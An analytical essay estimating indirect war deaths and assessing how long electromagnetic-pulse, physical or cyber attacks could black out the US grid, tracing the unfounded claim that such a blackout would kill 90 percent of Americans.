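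Even so, the estimate is a useful check on the blackout figures. Gaza had almost no grid electricity for those 15 months. Its excess non-violent deaths averaged about eight per million people per day, within the range of four to 17 for measured blackouts. The match is partly coincidence, since Gazans had also lost hospitals, homes and much of their food supply, while aid and generators replaced some of this. But it shows that a long loss of electricity doesn't always push the death rate far above that range if some food, fuel and medicine keep arriving.

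Researchers couldn't visit households in Tigray, northern Ethiopia, after the war of 2020 to 2022, so for *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, McGowan, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues (2025) asked 791 Tigrayans living abroad about their relatives. Respondents reported 310 wartime deaths in Tigray, 72 percent of them from intentional or war-related injuries and 21 percent from starvation or disease. The researchers estimated that the war had killed more than 102,000 people aged 15 and over.

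The survey almost certainly missed many child deaths. It implies that only one in 1,000 Tigrayan children died before the age of five in the years before the war, whereas the national figure was about 50 in 1,000. If relatives abroad don't hear about the deaths of babies, or don't report them, a survey like this will understate deaths from hunger and disease far more than deaths from violence.

*War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 61,202 people (22,286 to 209,151) died from all causes in Khartoum State during the first 14 months of the war, including 26,024 from intentional injuries. The study used the overlap between three lists of the dead, two from online surveys and one from obituaries on social media, to estimate how many deaths were on none of them. The fewer names the lists share, the more deaths they have probably missed.

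Many of the other 35,000 people would have died in peacetime, so not all of their deaths can be called indirect deaths from the war. Dahab has said that the death rate rose by about half, according to Dabanga's *Sudan researcher*. That implies about 41,000 deaths in the same length of peacetime, more than all the non-violent deaths in the estimate. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the war prevented deaths from disease. More likely, the outdated pre-war death rate was too high for this comparison or the lists missed many people who died of illness. Children under 15 made up no more than 5 percent of the deaths on any list.

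The choice of list also affects the apparent causes of death. Intentional injuries accounted for 58 percent of deaths in the social media obituaries but 38 percent in the private survey, perhaps because people are more likely to publicise a killing. Devi reports estimates of 150,000 to 400,000 deaths for the whole country, and no study has reliably divided them into direct and indirect deaths.

### The dispute over 5.4 million deaths in Congo

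The war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is the best-known example of one in which weapons killed few of the dead. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, ran mortality surveys there and estimated 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* attributes about 95 percent of the deaths to causes other than weapons, or 19 indirect deaths for each direct one.

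The main dispute is over Congo's death rate just before the war, which nobody had measured. The International Rescue Committee (IRC) used the average for sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people per month, as its baseline. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, argued for a baseline of 2.0 because Congo had been poorer and less healthy than the average for years.

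In a country of about 50 million people, that difference of half a death per 1,000 amounts to 25,000 deaths a month, or 2.6 million over the whole period, nearly half of the IRC's total. The Canadian group also argued that the first two surveys had covered areas that did not represent eastern Congo. Two Belgian demographers, using population data instead of mortality surveys, estimated only about 200,000 excess deaths up to 2004.

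The IRC's defenders can point to higher death rates in the war-torn east than in the west, and to the fact that in some places deaths from disease fell when the violence did. But the national death rate was still a little over two per 1,000 per month in 2007, years after the main war had ended. The damage may have lasted a long time, or such a rate may have been normal for Congo. Without a pre-war measurement, the surveys can't show which explanation is right.

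The higher baseline seems more plausible, because Congo's health system had been falling apart long before 1998. Using it would reduce the total to about 2.8 million. If weapons killed 5 percent of the original 5.4 million, or 270,000 people, the indirect share would still be about 90 percent. The Belgian estimate is harder to reconcile with the others, because its total is lower than those 270,000 direct deaths. The dispute casts serious doubt on the size of the toll, but much less on the conclusion that most of the deaths were indirect.

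### Can the four-to-one ratio be applied to other wars?

The Geneva Declaration Secretariat's average of four indirect deaths for each direct death is now commonly used to estimate the toll of wars that nobody has surveyed. In 2023, Brown University's Costs of War project applied it to Afghanistan, Pakistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen, multiplying over 900,000 direct deaths by four to get 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths, for a total of at least 4.5 million. Because the project assumed the ratio, its estimate isn't further evidence that the ratio is correct.

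Estimates for particular wars vary enormously. The last column below is a rough calculation of indirect deaths divided by the population and the length of the war.

| War | Indirect deaths per direct death | Indirect share | Indirect deaths per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.02 | 2% | 100 |
| Gaza, to January 2025 | 0.1 | 10% | 3,100 |
| Germany, 1914–18 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 17–28% | 1,500 to 2,600 |
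| Yemen, 2015–19, surveys | 0.5 | 33% | 400 |
| Yemen, 2015–21, model | 1.4 | 59% | 1,100 |
| Congo, 1998–2007, higher baseline | 9 | 90% | 6,000 |
| Congo, 1998–2007, IRC baseline | 19 | 95% | 12,000 |

The Kosovo figures come from a register of named victims cited by Spagat and colleagues. It lists 13,517 deaths, 281 of them classified as indirect. Such a register probably misses many indirect deaths, but it would have to miss more than 50,000, in a territory of about 2 million people, for there to be four indirect deaths for every direct one.

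The ratio of indirect to direct deaths can be low even when many people die indirectly. Gaza's ratio is far lower than the one in the Yemen model, yet its indirect death rate was nearly three times as high. Its ratio is low because bombing killed so many people, and heavier bombing lowers the ratio even when hunger and disease are getting worse.

The conditions the Secretariat listed suggest that the ratio is lower in richer countries and shorter wars. Well-fed, vaccinated children can survive a few months of shortage that would kill malnourished ones, and richer families have savings to live on. Kosovo, Gaza and Germany all fit this pattern, but Kosovo and Gaza don't isolate the effect of wealth, because those wars also involved a great deal of direct violence or deaths were counted over a short period.

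However, rich countries have weaknesses that these wars hardly tested. They have more old people, more patients who depend on machines and daily medicines, and cities that rely on electricity for nearly everything. Germany in 1914 had many more farm workers and horses than any rich country has now. No modern rich country has gone a year without both electricity and outside supplies, so we can't tell from past wars whether the ratio would be low in one that did.

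The ratio also fails when direct deaths are very few or very many. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity for months might kill nobody directly, so multiplying direct deaths by four would predict no indirect deaths. A nuclear attack that directly killed 30 percent of a population could not cause four times as many indirect deaths, because only 70 percent of the population would be left.

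## How widely and how long an attack could cut off electricity

To estimate the deaths from an attack on a power grid, researchers need to know how many people would lose electricity and for how long. Forecasts differ enormously, even for a single kind of attack. Studies of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) have produced forecasts close to 150 million person-days without power and others close to 87 billion, nearly 600 times as many. The lower figure is equivalent to 50 million people losing power for three days, roughly as in the North American blackout of 2003, and the higher to about 70 percent of Americans losing it for a year.

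### How a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere affects a grid

The pulse does its damage by driving currents through wires. It doesn't directly harm people, and the explosion is too high for its heat or blast to reach the ground. Engineers divide the pulse into three parts, E1, E2 and E3.

The first pulse, E1, starts when gamma rays from the explosion travel downwards and knock electrons out of molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and because so many turn together, they radiate an intense pulse towards the ground. It reaches full strength in about 2.5 billionths of a second. Cables pick it up like aerials and carry the surge into the equipment connected to them.

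Electronics that run on a few volts can fail when they receive thousands. The exposed equipment on a power grid includes control computers, communications systems and protective relays, which detect faults and trigger circuit breakers to disconnect lines. E1 can also make electricity arc across the insulators on local power lines, which could cut off homes even if the high-voltage network survived.

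E2 resembles the surge from a nearby lightning strike. Grids already have lightning protection, so E2 matters mainly if E1 has just disabled that protection.

E3 is much slower and can last for minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* (2008) describes two phases, blast and heave. In the blast phase, the expanding fireball, which conducts electricity, distorts the Earth's magnetic field. In the heave phase, a patch of heated, electrically charged air below the explosion rises and distorts the field again. The changing magnetic field produces an electric field at the ground, which drives a current along transmission lines and into the earth through the transformers at each end. Solar storms have a similar effect, which is usually weaker but lasts much longer.

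Transformers are built for alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The E3 current barely changes from one second to the next, so it magnetises the transformer's iron core in one direction until, for part of every cycle, the core can't be magnetised any further. The transformer then sends distorted current into the network and heats up in spots. It also draws far more reactive power, which operators need to keep the voltage up. If they run short, the voltage collapses and a whole region loses power, possibly with little damage to equipment.

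In March 1989, a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid within about 90 seconds and cut off six million customers. The quick collapse probably saved transformers from overheating, according to the review article *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019). The same storm did destroy a large transformer at a power station in New Jersey. A grid that fails early may therefore be easier to restore than one that keeps running while its transformers heat up.

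### How engineers measure the pulse

Researchers give the strength of each part as an electric field. The usual worst case for E1 is 50,000 volts per metre. For E3, the disputed figures run from 25 to 85 volts per kilometre, which is roughly a million times weaker. E3 can still do harm because it lasts so long and because the voltage adds up along a line:

induced voltage = field strength × length of line in the direction of the field

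For example, a 100-kilometre line lying along a field of 35 volts per kilometre picks up 3,500 volts. If the line, its transformers and their earth connections have a total resistance of 10 ohms, the current is 350 amperes. The current in a real grid is harder to calculate because the field varies in strength and direction from place to place. The field is stronger over rock that conducts electricity poorly.

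Measurements from real explosions are scarce and old. An American nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 put out 36 strings of street lights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and Soviet tests over Kazakhstan reportedly damaged communications and power supplies. Neither country has held such tests since a 1963 treaty banned them. Forecasts for a modern grid combine those data with computer models and laboratory tests of components.

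### What the main studies found

The EMP Commission, a panel that the US Congress set up in 2001, has made the most alarming official forecasts. In 2004 it warned of widespread damage to unprotected electronics for "an extended period". Its 2008 report, *Critical National Infrastructures*, called the collapse of the grid in the area attacked virtually certain and estimated that restoration would take weeks to months at best. Its 2017 report, *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)*, said the blackout "could plausibly last a year or longer".

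The Commission had laboratory tests of relays and control equipment, but no reliable way to estimate how their failure would affect a whole grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the industry body that writes reliability standards, told it that no existing model could predict the effect of so many failures at once. The Commission therefore relied on expert judgement to describe the collapse. It had also commissioned a government simulation, but did not consider it realistic because the simulation left out physical damage. For the year-long blackout, the 2017 report cites a study called *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, an odd source for an estimate of grid repair time.

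Much of the technical support for the EMP Commission's view comes from Metatech, a Californian engineering consultancy that produced a series of reports in 2010. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, sponsored the reports with the US departments of energy and homeland security (FERC, *Acknowledgement of Support*, 2020). Metatech calculated that one explosion could collapse the entire American grid. FERC's *Electromagnetic Pulse*, a summary of the reports, warned of outages that could last for months or longer. But Metatech had also assessed the E1 threat for the EMP Commission in 2003 and 2004, so its agreement with the EMP Commission is not independent confirmation.

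The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit funded by electric utilities, reached a very different conclusion. In 2017 it found that E3 alone could cause a voltage collapse across several states or more, but none of its scenarios brought down the whole country's grid. EPRI (2019) reported the results of a three-year project, begun in 2016, that tested equipment and modelled the grid using scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, the project found that E1 and E3 together could black out a region, damage to large transformers would be minimal, and recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided that utilities had installed protection against E1.

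| Study | Basis | Extent of blackout | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMP Commission, 2008 | Component tests and expert judgement | One or more of the three US grids, perhaps 70 percent of the country or more | Weeks to months at best |
| Metatech, 2010 | Simulated currents in transformers | Whole country | Possibly months or longer |
| EMP Commission, 2017 | E3 field scaled from Soviet tests | Nationwide | Could be a year or longer |
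| EPRI, 2019 | Los Alamos fields, relay tests and heat models | Regional | Like other large blackouts, if E1 protection is in place |

### How many large transformers would fail?

The EMP Commission wants utilities to plan for an E3 field of 85 volts per kilometre, which its staff derived by scaling up measurements from two Soviet tests in 1962. EPRI used a Los Alamos field that peaks at 35 volts per kilometre. The Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) builds on the department's January 2021 benchmarks of 25 volts per kilometre for existing threats and 50 for possible future ones.

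EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) applied the new benchmarks. It combined the department's field strengths with the Commission's map of how the field weakens with distance, then simulated a single explosion above each of 11 hypothetical locations. It calculated how hot the windings and metal parts of every transformer in the American high-voltage network would get and compared the results with published temperature limits.

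| Field used | Heat models | Transformers at risk, lowest to highest of 11 locations |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 35 volts per km | 5 (as in 2019) | 3 to 21 |
| Los Alamos, 35 volts per km | 89 | 13 to 49 |
| Los Alamos, 35 volts per km | 88 (one design removed) | 3 to 21 |
| Department of Energy, 25 volts per km | 89 | 0 to 1 |
| Department of Energy, 50 volts per km | 89 | 2 to 8 |

The Los Alamos field has a lower peak but put far more transformers at risk than the other field, because it covers a much larger area and changes direction over time. The other field reaches its peak over only about 1,000 square kilometres. Much of the damage therefore depends on a field's area and direction, not only on whether its peak is 35 or 85 volts per kilometre.

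EPRI also judged damage differently from Metatech. According to the *EMP/GMD Phase 0 Report* (Rivera, Backhaus and colleagues, 2016), a Los Alamos review of the earlier work, Metatech counted a transformer as "at risk" if the induced current exceeded 90 amperes per phase. That threshold leaves out how long the current flows, which matters because metal takes time to heat up. In EPRI's models, even 5,000 amperes during the blast phase, which lasts about 12 seconds, did not push any transformer over its temperature limit. The heave phase lasts for minutes and is much more dangerous, but a count based on current alone probably includes many transformers that would survive.

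Some of EPRI's assumptions exaggerate the damage. It didn't know the design of each transformer, so it gave every one the hottest result from all 89 models, and it assumed that the grid would stay up and keep the currents flowing. Almost all of the increase from 21 to 49 came from one design, which may be rare. Other assumptions understate the damage. EPRI considered only one explosion, ignored any harm from E1, and relied on heat models, although the Commission had recommended testing large transformers until they failed.

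EPRI did not model the Commission's figure of 85 volts per kilometre, so its results don't directly refute the Commission. But the number of damaged transformers would have to rise very steeply, from eight to hundreds, between 50 and 85 volts per kilometre. EPRI has the better case on transformers, at least for a single explosion.

### Could damaged electronics cause a long blackout anyway?

EPRI's case is weaker on E1. In 2019 the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of specialists from the US military, government, universities and industry, objected in OTH Journal that EPRI had studied transmission lines and substations but not power stations or local distribution. Relays had also malfunctioned at much lower voltages in the Commission's tests than in EPRI's, and EPRI did not disclose which models it had tested. If the relays in use are more like those the Commission tested, many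 more would fail.

EPRI estimated that E1 could damage or disrupt relays at about 5 percent of the line terminals in one of the country's three grids, or 15 percent with a stronger pulse, and regarded this as a moderate problem. The task force objected that a few lines touching trees had started the 2003 blackout, which affected 50 million people, yet EPRI expected thousands of simultaneous relay failures to cut off only about 40 percent as much demand as that blackout did. The objection is strong because cascades depend on how the remaining equipment reacts. EPRI had acknowledged that its finding on E1 was not conclusive, partly because nobody knows how damaged relays would behave.

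EPRI has since moved closer to its critics' view of how extensive the damage could be. A researcher said in the EPRI Journal article *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a HEMP would hit everything, not just the transmission system. Later preliminary work by EPRI found that E1 could damage or disrupt electronics and insulation in local distribution networks on a wide scale.

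The largest gap in the evidence is how E1 would affect power stations. The Commission argued that a control failure during an emergency shutdown could wreck a station's turbine or boiler, and that repairs could take months or years. Most stations have several layers of protection, and very few were damaged in earlier blackouts. But nobody has tested a whole modern power station against E1, and the Commission considered such a test infeasible.

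EPRI's most reassuring forecast, a normal recovery time, applies only to a grid with E1 protection. In 2016 federal auditors found that agencies had carried out none of the essential measures the Commission had recommended, and the 2019 review concluded that nobody had hardened the American grid.

Both sides have also questioned each other's motives and methods. Utilities fund EPRI and would have to pay for any protection it recommended. The task force accused EPRI of a history of providing plausible scientific arguments for policies the industry already wanted. The task force isn't neutral either, since it urged the government to adopt the Commission's recommendations. NERC complained that nobody could independently confirm Metatech's work because its code was proprietary.

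The 2019 review called the E3 studies incompatible and predicted that readers would choose between them mainly by which organisation they trusted. That is too pessimistic now that EPRI's 2022 comparison lets readers see how much the result changes with each field and heat model. Secure the Grid's advocacy report *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) still describes a prolonged blackout from solar storms as 100 percent certain unless utilities stop assuming that their transformers are invulnerable. The published transformer models support far less certainty.

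### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need outside electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and fuel systems run on it. After an ordinary blackout, operators bring in power from neighbouring areas that still have it, as Spain did in April 2025 with help from France and Morocco. If no neighbouring grid has power, operators need a "black start", which begins with the few stations that can start on their own, mostly hydroelectric plants and small gas or diesel units.

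Operators then connect one of these stations to a matching amount of demand, use it to start a larger station, add more demand and repeat the process. If generation and demand don't match closely, the frequency drifts, the equipment disconnects itself and operators have to begin again. The process gets easier as the restored area grows.

Rivera and colleagues compared three large blackouts that caused little lasting damage. In 1989, Quebec restored nearly all its supply in nine hours, even though transformer damage had put 1,800 megawatts of generation out of action. In 2015, Turkey restored 95 percent of demand in about nine hours. After the 2003 North American blackout, the affected region had most of its power back within three days.

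Rivera and colleagues expected a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) to cause longer delays for several reasons. Operators can't safely switch a line back on until enough of its relays work. If local networks have failed, there may be too little demand to balance the first power stations. If communications are also down, crews would have to travel to substations to find out what had happened. Rivera and colleagues did not estimate how long this would take, but replacing thousands of relays seems likely to take weeks or more, and longer if the crews were short of fuel and food.

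### Replacing large transformers

Large power transformers are custom-built and very heavy, and few factories make them. In 2008 the EMP Commission put the wait for a new one at nearly three years. It counted about 2,000 in the United States at the highest voltages (345,000 volts and above) and put world production at under 100 a year. The production figure is almost certainly out of date, but by 2025 American buyers still typically waited about two and a half years, because demand had outgrown factory capacity.

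The time needed to replace destroyed transformers depends heavily on how many are lost. Metatech once estimated that a solar storm as strong as the one in 1921 could damage or destroy over 300 large transformers in the United States. Even if every factory in the world supplied only the United States, replacing that many at the 2008 production rate would take more than three years, while replacing 49 would take about six months.

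However, power can return before replacement transformers arrive. Operators can send power by other routes, move spares from elsewhere, or run part of the network at reduced capacity, as Quebec did in 1989. A country that had lost 300 transformers might ration electricity for years, but long before the last replacement arrived it would probably have some electricity, which could be enough to keep waterworks and hospitals running.

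### Physical attack

The best-known estimate of what a physical attack could do comes from FERC, which identified 30 critical points on the American high-voltage network. According to the 2019 review, losing various combinations of nine at once could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. The review calls the critical points transformers, but the *Wall Street Journal*'s original 2014 report was about substations, which often contain several transformers each.

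FERC has not published the analysis, so outsiders can't check its assumptions about demand or the operators' response. The United States also has three largely separate grids, which makes it difficult for one cascade to cross the country. Even if the finding is correct, it concerns how far a blackout would spread. How long the blackout lasted would depend on how much equipment the attackers had destroyed and whether they could strike again.

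Actual peacetime attacks have had much smaller effects. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation, but operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. An attack on two substations in North Carolina in 2022 cut off about 45,000 customers for several days. These attacks were small, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a coordinated one. In a study of terrorism and the power system, the National Academies were most concerned about high-voltage transformers because replacing them can take months or years.

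The wars in Iraq and Ukraine provide better evidence about long outages. Iraq lost nearly all its electricity for weeks and some of it for months, while outages in Ukraine have recurred for years.

### Cyberattack and the rise in AI-assisted attacks

The best-documented blackouts caused by hackers were short. In December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours, and a year later another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In both cases workers restored power by operating equipment by hand.

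A lasting blackout would probably be much harder to cause. Power companies use different equipment and software, so a cyberattack that works on one may fail on another. A blackout also alerts the defenders, who can then disconnect the affected computers. Most importantly, a cyberattack usually leaves the lines and transformers intact, so crews don't have to wait years for replacements.

The strongest counterargument is that some cyberattacks can break machinery. In 2007 a US government laboratory wrecked a diesel generator this way in a test. Manual operation may also be harder in the United States than it was in Ukraine. The Congressional Research Service noted that automation had allowed companies to employ fewer people who knew how to run their systems by hand. The EMP Commission warned in a 2017 report that an attack might black out much of the country "for extended intervals", but it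 did not say how long. Blouin and colleagues included a year-long recovery from a cyberattack in their famine model, far beyond anything hackers have so far achieved.

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September 2026 (CyberScoop, November 2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*Newsweek*, December 2026).

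AI changes the likelihood of a blackout more than its length. If AI agents can adapt an attack to each company's systems, the differences between those systems will protect the grid less than they used to. Attackers could then hit many companies at once, or return as soon as power came back, and specialist repair teams could not reach every company at the same time. Outages of days or even weeks would become more plausible. But attackers would still need to destroy equipment to make an outage last for months, and defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses.

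### How long could each kind of attack cut off power?

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each kind of attack could cut off most of a large region's electricity for a given time. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Kind of attack | Hours to days | Weeks | Months | A year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Strong: it has happened on a smaller scale | Weak: would probably need damaged equipment or repeated attacks | Very weak | None beyond assumed scenarios |
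| One coordinated physical attack | Moderate: local cases and unpublished federal analysis | Moderate: depends on spares | Weak: would need many destroyed transformers | Very weak |
| Repeated physical attacks in a war | Strong | Strong: Iraq in 1991 | Strong for partial supply, weak for near-total loss | Strong for repeated cuts, very weak for near-total loss |
| HEMP, grid protected against E1 | Moderate: models and tests | Weak | Very weak | Very weak |
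| HEMP, unprotected grid | Moderate to strong | Moderate: relays and communications need repair | Weak: mostly expert judgement | Very weak: no published calculation of repair times |

On HEMP, the two sides come closest to agreeing on a blackout across several states. A nationwide blackout is possible, particularly with more than one explosion, which EPRI did not model. The whole country would go without any power for a year only if crews failed throughout that time to restart even isolated parts of the grid. No published study has shown why they would fail, although hunger and disorder among the crews and their families could be one reason.

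## The claim that a year without power would kill 90 percent of Americans

The best-known estimate is that 90 percent of Americans, or about 300 million people today, would die if the whole United States lost electricity for a year. That is more than 200 times the 0.4 percent that a straight-line projection from measured blackouts gives. The 90 percent figure comes from a novel that a congressman described at a hearing, but people who want the government to protect the grid often credit it to the EMP Commission.

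### Where the figure came from

On 10 July 2008 the physicist William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission, testified to the House Armed Services Committee. Representative Roscoe Bartlett of Maryland, who had campaigned for years to draw attention to EMP, told him about William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which Bartlett had read before publication. In the novel, attackers launch a missile from a ship and detonate a nuclear weapon 300 miles above Nebraska. Infrastructure fails across the country, and a year later 90 percent of Americans are dead. Only 25,000 people survive in New York City. Even in the hills of North Carolina, where the novel is set, 80 percent have died.

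Bartlett said he understood this to be a realistic assessment. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range" (House Armed Services Committee, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). He added that there was no experience of losing the infrastructure in a country of 300 million people, most of whom don't produce their own food. He said ten percent would be 30 million people, which was "probably the range where we could survive as a basically rural economy".

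Graham started with the novel's figure of 90 percent and compared it with a rough picture of a rural country. He did not derive the figure from estimates of the food supply or deaths from each cause. The comparison was also too loose to test the figure. If Forstchen had chosen a death rate of 80 percent instead, the 60 million survivors would have matched the US population of the late 1880s, when the country was still mostly rural.

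Expert opinion is some evidence, but the commissioners' expertise was not in estimating deaths. Johns Hopkins APL (2022) describes several as experts in the physics and effects of EMP, and others as deeply familiar with infrastructure such as energy and telecommunications. That knowledge helps in judging whether a grid would fail, but much less in judging how many people would starve.

Graham also agreed too readily when Bartlett said that after a strong attack the only way to travel would be on foot, unless you had an old car and could find petrol for it. Graham replied that all the Commission's data supported this description. But the Commission's tests had found only minor damage to vehicles at 50,000 volts per metre, according to the 2019 review *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*. Bartlett was asking about a weapon up to four times as strong, so he may have been right,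 but those tests don't show it.

### The earlier "factor of ten"

The idea behind the figure was at least nine years older. At a hearing in Maryland on 1 June 1999, Bartlett asked what would happen if the grid took a year to restore. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who later joined the EMP Commission, offered what he called a "loose, informal characterization". He said the attack would be like a time machine that moved the continent back about a century, and that the population would shrink to the country's carrying capacity, the number of people it could feed with its remaining technology.

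In the House Small Business Committee's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1999), Bartlett objected that the population was very different from that of Thomas Jefferson's time. Wood answered, "Within a factor of ten," and said that tens of millions of Americans would be left.

"Within a factor of ten" means that at least a tenth of the population would survive, which is a limit rather than an estimate. Wood was less cautious on 22 July 2004, when the Commission presented its first report. Bartlett guessed that the population might shrink by "a good two-thirds". Wood replied that the continent's population late in the 19th century had been "almost a factor of 10 smaller", according to the House Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the U.S* (2005). He was wrong, because the census counted 63 million Americans in 1890 and 76 million in 1900, so the population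 of 2004 was only about four or five times as large.

Bartlett retold the 1999 conversation at the 2004 hearing and again in a House speech in June 2005, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted. In his version, Wood calmly said that the population would shrink until the technology could support it. Bartlett left out Wood's warning that the picture was loose and informal.

The transcripts don't show where Forstchen got the factor of ten, but he may have taken it from testimony like Wood's. If so, Graham was confirming a number that came from a member of his own commission.

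### How the figure spread

Graham endorsed the novel's figure at the same hearing where he presented the Commission's 2008 report on infrastructure, which may be why people later thought the figure was in the report. The passage on deaths that the Congressional Research Service quotes from the report has no number. The Commission warned there that after a long loss of power "many people may ultimately die" in cities and suburbs for lack of basic necessities. It was just as general in 2004, when it wrote of "irreversible effects on the country's ability to support its population", as quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*.

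James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, did much to spread the number but credited it to different sources over time. In testimony from July 2014, posted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2014), he attributed an estimate of two-thirds to the EMP Commission and one close to 90 percent to "other experts". A year later, in written testimony to the Senate, Woolsey (2015) credited the Commission with warning that "up to 90 percent" could die. When a senator questioned him at that hearing, he gave both estimates and said the Commission's 2008 report dealt with the subject briefly, according to Power Magazine's *Expert*.

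The two-thirds estimate has no better basis than the 90 percent figure. It appears to be a guess Bartlett made in 2004 while asking Wood a question, but The National Interest presents the exchange as Graham and Wood explaining why two-thirds or more of Americans could die.

Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked on the Commission's staff, told a House hearing in May 2015 that a solar storm or a nuclear EMP attack could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans". *The EMP Threat* (Pry 2015) gives no calculation for this figure.

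Congress later re-established the Commission, and in 2017 its members again gave no percentage. They wrote that a long blackout could kill "a large fraction of the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*. But Pry also wrote a separate report for the Commission, in which "Nine of 10 Americans are dead", as the Washington Examiner's *New EMP warning* quotes it. A reader could easily mistake Pry's scenario for a finding by the whole Commission. The commissioners' mandate ended that June, and the EMP Commission's *2017 Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) says they were unable to finish the work Congress had given them.

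The 2019 review found no published model behind the 90 percent figure and could not trace the claim to a primary source. It cites Pry's 2015 statement and notes that Graham gave no estimate of deaths in his 2004 testimony, but it doesn't mention the 2008 exchange. High Frontier, a group that campaigns for missile defence, had already retold that exchange in a 2016 article, *First Truths*.

### The argument behind the number

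A guess can still be right, so it is worth asking whether a good argument leads to 90 percent. Wood and Graham's remarks suggest one with five premises:

1. The whole country loses power.
2. The power stays off for about a year.
3. People repair, improvise or import very little in that time.
4. The number of people who can live in the country falls to what it could support before electricity.
5. Everyone above that number dies within the year.

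The evidence that any attack could bring about the first two is very weak. The rest of this section still assumes that they come true, because the claim is about what would follow.

### Would people repair, improvise or import very little?

Graham gave the best argument for the third premise in 2004. After an ordinary disaster, crews and supplies come in from the edges of the damaged area. A high-altitude explosion could affect too large an area for enough help to arrive quickly. Power, telecommunications and transport also depend on one another, so Graham called repairing them all at once a "multidimensional chicken-and-egg problem". Wood had pointed out in 1999 that engineers would struggle to find which parts had failed because their test equipment would be damaged too.

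These are good reasons to expect very slow progress in the first weeks, but they are weaker over a full year, since a cargo ship can cross the Atlantic in about two weeks. Wood himself described studies from the 1970s of how America might recover from a full nuclear war. In those studies, the country was stuck in the early 20th century only until electrical equipment began to arrive from abroad.

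A small supply of electricity would also make a large difference, because American water and sewage systems use only a few percent of the country's electricity. At the 2015 Senate hearing, the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that utilities prepare to split the grid quickly into islands, each running on whatever local generation it had. Creating islands without that preparation would be harder, but engineers would have twelve months to get some working.

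Feeding the United States with foreign aid would be a huge task, but not an impossible one. Aid agencies plan on about 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, which is roughly 0.6 kilograms of grain. Feeding 340 million people for a year would therefore take about 75 million tonnes, or around 15 percent of the normal international grain trade. However, the United States is one of the largest grain exporters, so the world would lose American grain just as Americans needed to import it.

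Aid depends on other countries still having power and being willing to help. In Pry's scenario, the attackers also black out Europe and Israel, and he suggested that one explosion above Omaha could do the same to Canada and Mexico. An enemy might also sink relief ships. The third premise is much more plausible under those conditions, but the scenario is then a world war rather than an American blackout.

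Migration could raise or lower the number of deaths. People who walked from the cities to farming regions would be nearer to food and could help to grow it, but they might also spread infections and eat the seed grain. Canada has only about 40 million people, so even if it still had power, it could take in only a small share of Americans.

### Did the population of the 1800s measure a limit on food?

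Wood defended the fourth premise by saying in 2004 that 70 percent of the population lived on farms in the late 19th century and fed the other 30 percent, whereas now 3 percent feed everyone else. Without fuel, he said, food production "would simply stop", because the horses and mules that once pulled the machinery are gone. The 2019 review puts the share living on farms lower, at nearly 40 percent in 1900 and less than 2 percent now. Wood may have been thinking of the rural population, which includes villages. Either way, very few Americans today know how to farm, and almost none could do it without machines.

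But the US population was small in the 1800s mainly because not enough people had yet been born there or immigrated, not because the country could not feed more. It exported large amounts of wheat and meat to Europe in the last decades of the century, while its population more than doubled in 40 years.

Graham's 30 million matches the US population in the 1860 census. By 1930 American farms fed about four times as many people, though only about one farm in ten had electricity. Some farms had tractors by then. The table shows how much the implied death toll depends on which year's population an analyst chooses as the limit.

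| Census year | US population | Deaths implied if the 304 million Americans of 2008 fell to that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 31 million | 90% |
| 1890 | 63 million | 79% |
| 1900 | 76 million | 75% |
| 1920 | 106 million | 65% |
| 1930 | 123 million | 60% |

Wood's time machine comparison goes back "about one century" from 1999. A return to the population of that time would mean a toll of about 75 percent, not 90. Bartlett's two-thirds corresponds to a return to the population of around 1920. In each of these years the land could have fed more people than were alive, so each percentage overstates the deaths that would follow from a return to that year's farming methods.

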